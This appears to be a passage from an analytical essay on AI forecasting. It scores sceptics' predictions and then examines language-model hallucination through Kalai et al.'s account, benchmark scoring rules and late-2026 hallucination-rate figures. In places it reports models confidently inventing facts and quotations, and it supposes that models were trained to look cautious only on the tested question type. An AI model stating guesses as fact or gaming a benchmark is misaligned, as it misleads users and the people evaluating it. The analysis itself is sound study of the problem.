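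Surveys of AI researchers show similar errors. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. Their combined estimate for writing a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in late 2022. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined estimate was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

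The same researchers gave 2116 as the year by which there is an even chance that every occupation could be fully automated. That is hard to reconcile with their answer of 2047 for machines that are better than humans at every task, because such machines should be able to do every job. The wording alone changed the answer by 69 years. Expert surveys are therefore useful for seeing which way opinion is moving, but a single date from one of them deserves little trust.

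### Capability, deployment and dates

The table sorts the main predictions into those about what machines can do (capability) and those about when and how widely people will use them (deployment).

| Forecaster | Prediction | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, 1979 | No specialised program will beat everyone at chess | Capability, never | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text-trained models will never learn that objects move with a table | Capability, never | Wrong |
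| Collins, 2018 | No fluency without full embedding in society | Capability, never | Wrong about everyday fluency. Open for a severe Turing test |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | No machine will master open-ended dialogue | Capability, never | Wrong in the ordinary sense |
| Hut, 1997 | Go may take a hundred years | Capability, dated | Wrong by about 80 years |
| Levy, 1968 | No computer will beat him within ten years | Capability, dated | Right |
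| Brooks, 2018 | No demonstration before 2026 of a robot that can get around most homes | Capability, dated | Right |
| Marcus, 2022 | AI will fail at least three of five tasks in 2029 | Capability, dated | Open |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis not in ten major cities before 2025 | Deployment, dated | Right |
| Brooks, 2018 | No taxi service between arbitrary places before 2032 | Deployment, dated | Wrong, or nearly |
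| Marcus, 2024 | OpenAI might not get another big funding round | Deployment, dated loosely | Wrong |

Critics seem to have predicted deployment better than capability, but the difference may have more to do with predicting "not yet" instead of "never" than with the subject. Almost all their deployment predictions had dates within about ten years, while most of their failed capability predictions were that something would never happen. Levy and Brooks put dates on their capability predictions, and those were right.

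Sceptics have also been much more reliable about machines that have to move about in the world than about software and money. They have been right for years about robots in homes and mostly right about cars, where Brooks's one large miss came in a city that Waymo had mapped and studied carefully. Marcus misjudged the money, and so did another forecaster, who reviewed his own predictions for 2025 and found that he had been slightly too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

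This table can't provide a success rate because it contains famous predictions by people who liked making them, and a sound but boring forecast from 1985 had little chance of being included. The same kind of model refuted all the claims about language within a few years, so they are closer to one large surprise than to several separate mistakes. "Never" predictions that still stand, such as Landgrebe and Smith's about general intelligence, can't count as successes. The table does show that confident experts have repeatedly said "never" about a definite task shortly before a machine did it, so a critic's confidence or standing can't replace an argument.

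Calculating a real success rate would require questions written down before anyone knew the answers. The tournament's next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts put it at 9 percent.

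## Judging a present claim: factual errors in language models

Language models still confidently state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, as they did when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Critics cite errors like this to argue that the whole approach will fail, much as Dreyfus cited AI's problem with common sense.

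### What the critics predict

Gary Marcus makes the argument most often. In an essay quoted in *RETHINKING A.I. PART 2* (Simanaitis, 2025), he says language models "have never been worthy of our trust", however large developers have made them. Big Think quotes him on a list of weaknesses that includes reliability and telling facts from misinformation: "None of those problems have been solved." In *Please*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) calls the models "compressed correlation engines, not minds" and describes a chatbot that listed a nonexistent second volume of a fantasy series and summarised its plot.

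Yann LeCun expects language models to become more useful for writing code, but says "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he thinks a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online. Factual errors are only a small part of his case, so he might still be right even if language models stopped making them.

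Marcus's predictions depend more directly on the errors, but they are hard to test. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it would not completely disappear. That forecast looks wrong unless "soon" means many years. *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* (Storchan, 2026) reports that about 1.8 billion people used AI in 2025, at least 550 million of them daily. Marcus told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that failing to eliminate hallucinations "limits your commercial potential", which is surely true but compatible with an enormous industry. His 2025 essay does give a date, predicting that by the end of the decade neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, "may well eclipse pure scaling". But "may well" is hard to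 score, and developers no longer rely on pure scaling.

The claim could be checked if it named an approach, a target and a date, for example that no system built around a language model will write factual reports as reliable as those of professional researchers by the end of 2029. To test this, a model and some professionals would write reports on the same unfamiliar subjects, with the same search tools, and checkers would count the false statements without knowing who wrote each report. The test allows search because people use the models with search, and it compares the models with professionals because people make mistakes too.

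Long reports are a better test than single questions. If a model gets each statement right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a 100-statement report has only a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of being error-free. Storchan points out that human checking can't keep up as tasks get longer and involve more statements. The critics' case is strongest here, because an error rate that sounds small could still make a system untrustworthy.

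### A proof that every model hallucinates

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to show that no one can eliminate hallucination from language models. Proofs like theirs use a diagonal argument. Given a list of questions and any list of models that a computer could generate, one can define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model on the list then gets infinitely many questions wrong.

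The mathematics is fine, but the result does badly on the earlier checklist for impossibility claims. It applies to every computer program, so it can't show that language models are worse than symbolic AI. It also rules out a model that can learn every function a computer can calculate, which nobody needs. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem to show that models need external aids such as search. Search often helps, but a model combined with a database and a search program is still a computer program, so the theorem applies to that too.

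A model can also fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. For example, nobody would notice if it failed only on questions longer than a million words, though there are infinitely many of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the general point in its title.

The biggest problem for the practical conclusion is the definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any output that doesn't match the true answer, including "I don't know", so a model that declined every question it was unsure of would still be hallucinating by this definition. The theorem shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't show that a model has to state falsehoods.

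### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give a more useful account, which starts with pretraining, the first stage of training. In this stage, developers train a model to predict a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which they then train further to make a chatbot.

The account compares producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Anyone can use a base model to take this test by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model misjudges many of the statements, it must also produce many false ones:

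share of false output ≥ 2 × share misjudged − *v*/*e* − *δ*

Here *v* is the number of valid answers to a question and *e* the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about. It can do no better than chance on the test, so it misjudges half the statements. With one right date and 364 wrong ones, the formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which is about how often a random guess would be wrong.

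Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are using a method from Alan Turing. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one that isn't in the sample. So if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because so many people have written it down, whereas random guessing would get it right about once in 365 attempts. So it is not literally true that language models "only ever make things up" and that when they are right, "that is by chance", as Fortune (2023) quotes the linguist Emily Bender as saying.

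This limit applies only to models whose probabilities match their training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It is consistent with the formula because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than people write it, which makes *δ* large. Developers can also make a chatbot give that answer somewhat more often after pretraining.

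Most tests of language models reward guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes the effect on a test called SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than a small GPT-5 model, but it answered three quarters of the questions wrongly. The GPT-5 model declined to answer more often and made fewer errors.

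Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 60 percent sure should say nothing. If it says nothing on ten such questions, the person asking avoids about four wrong answers but also misses about six right ones. That is a good trade for drug doses, but hardly for ideas about what to read next.

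### How often they guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition of its "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of a partial answer or none. In the firm's tests of October and November 2026, the rate ranged from 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

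The 59 percent is a share of the questions Astra did not answer correctly, not of all the answers it gave. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the other 35, it gives about 21 wrong answers, which is 24 percent of its 86 answers. These are also hard questions that most people would never ask. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* mistakenly defines the rate as a share of all answers. It reports a model with 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent hallucination rate, which under that definition would add up to 142 percent.

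A low rate doesn't prove much by itself either, since a program that never answered anything would score zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in the firm's results, at 1 percent.

The firm's net score is more informative, because it subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Readers can also combine it with the other figures to work out how many answers of each kind a model gave. On the October version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22 percent wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, so it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Per hundred questions, Carbon gave about nine fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon's caution probably explains only part of the gap in right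 answers, since Fable may also know more.

| Model | Results published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Early 2026 | About 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |

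The October and November figures come from a new version of the test, without the questions that had become too easy, so small differences from earlier figures, such as the apparent rise from 51 to 59 percent, mean little. Google's improvement is much too large to explain this way. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro got 53 percent of the questions right, and with a rate of 88 percent it must have got about 41 percent wrong. Carbon got slightly more right on a harder set of questions and only about 5 percent wrong. OpenAI's progress has been slower and less steady, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's share of correct answers was four percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that it guessed far less.

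### Is this a patch?

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues blamed models' factual errors on how the main tests are scored. Their explanation implies that models should guess less once those tests penalise wrong answers. Four months later, Artificial Analysis added its hallucination test to the overall index it uses to rank models, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Hallucination rates then fell sharply for Google's models and, eventually, for OpenAI's. This fits the prediction, but it was not a controlled experiment. Developers were already working on the problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released after the change, had a rate of 92 percent.

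Developers might also have trained their models for this test. They don't seem to have had them memorize the published questions, since 86 models did almost equally well on questions the firm keeps private. But a model could still have learned to be cautious only about short factual questions. By the standard in the earlier section on degenerating programmes, the remedy counts for much more if it also works on tasks it wasn't made for.

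There is some evidence that reasoning reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But reasoning can't supply a birthday the model never learned, and if a search doesn't find it either, a model that has learned to guess will still guess.

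The evidence from everyday use is less encouraging. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that grounding answers in retrieved documents has made them more accurate but not fully reliable. In May 2026, the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier that year, a reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI had made up. We can't judge from such stories how common these errors are, or whether they are becoming rarer, because nobody counts the accurate quotations. But the stories do show that a model can score well on short questions and still not be safe to copy from.

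### Does anything else do better?

City St George's, a London university, says that the neurosymbolic approach Marcus favours "should create an AI that will never hallucinate". A logic program adds only what follows from its premises, but if a premise is false, its conclusions can be false too. In the system the university describes, some of the knowledge comes from analysing training data, so somebody still has to make sure that this knowledge is true.

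Marcus can point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he counts as neurosymbolic. Its success is impressive, but it is not evidence about how well neurosymbolic systems would answer open-ended factual questions. LeCun's company had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026 and had given no definite date for its first model. It aims to build AI that understands the physical world, which would not obviously help a model recall facts such as birthdays.

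An ordinary database does not invent answers, so it has solved a problem that language models have not, at least for the questions it covers. But no rival answers as wide a range of questions with fewer errors. In Laudan's terms, factual errors are therefore still mostly an unsolved problem for language models rather than an anomaly.

Some researchers who think the errors are permanent still want to use the models. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati recommends combining language models with verifiers, either people or other programs. Mathematicians already do this when they use Lean to check a proof a model wrote, but few other subjects have a checker that good.

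### A worked update

Suppose that in November 2025 someone thought there was a 50% chance that language models had a serious limit, meaning that developers couldn't make wrong answers much rarer without also losing many right ones. Two relevant pieces of evidence appeared over the next year.

The best models improved a great deal, and Google's gave far fewer wrong answers without giving fewer right ones. Say that this had a probability of 0.2 if there is a limit and 0.6 if there isn't. Hallucinations also persisted. This was likely either way, because one year is a short time to get rid of them, so say 0.95 with a limit and 0.8 without. The odds of a limit start at 1 to 1 and become

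1 × (0.2 / 0.6) × (0.95 / 0.8) = 0.40

which is a probability of 28 percent. Nearly all of the change comes from the improvement. The persistence of the problem, which critics mention most often, raises the odds by less than a fifth. Someone who began at 80 percent would now be at 61, and someone who began at 20 would be at 9. These inputs are judgements, and a critic who thinks that developers simply trained for the test should bring 0.2 and 0.6 closer together.

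The claim about professional reports is more likely to come true than this suggests, because models could miss the target even without a limit. If there is a limit, assume that they will miss it. If there isn't, say that they have a 40 percent chance of missing it, since three years is not long and a report with 100 statements is much harder than a single question. The chance that the critics are right about 2029 is then

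0.28 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.57

So it is reasonable to bet on the critics' dated claim while doubting their explanation.

A test by the end of 2027 would help to decide whether the limit exists. A model would pass if, without looking anything up, it got at least 70 percent right and at most 3 percent wrong on new questions as hard as those in the October test. That would roughly combine Fable's accuracy with Carbon's low error rate. If the probability of a pass is 0.1 with a limit and 0.6 without one, a pass would lower the probability of a limit from 28 percent to about 6 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 47 percent.

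Marcus told Hoffmann that you can't tell a language model not to hallucinate and expect it to obey. Testers could also check this claim now by instructing a model to answer only when it is more than 50, 75 or 90 percent sure, and counting its errors at each level. If the model follows the instruction, at most 50, 25 and 10 percent of its answers should be wrong. If the error rate stays about the same at every level, Marcus is right about that model, and the low error rates on the published test probably reflect a general tendency to decline questions rather than an ability to tell which answers are likely to be right.

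The strongest result for Marcus by the end of 2029 would be a neurosymbolic system that gave at least as many correct answers as the best language model on the same questions, with far fewer errors. Such a system would probably include a language model, so both sides could claim the credit. They could settle this by switching off the symbolic part and checking whether the errors return. If they do, the symbolic part was preventing them.
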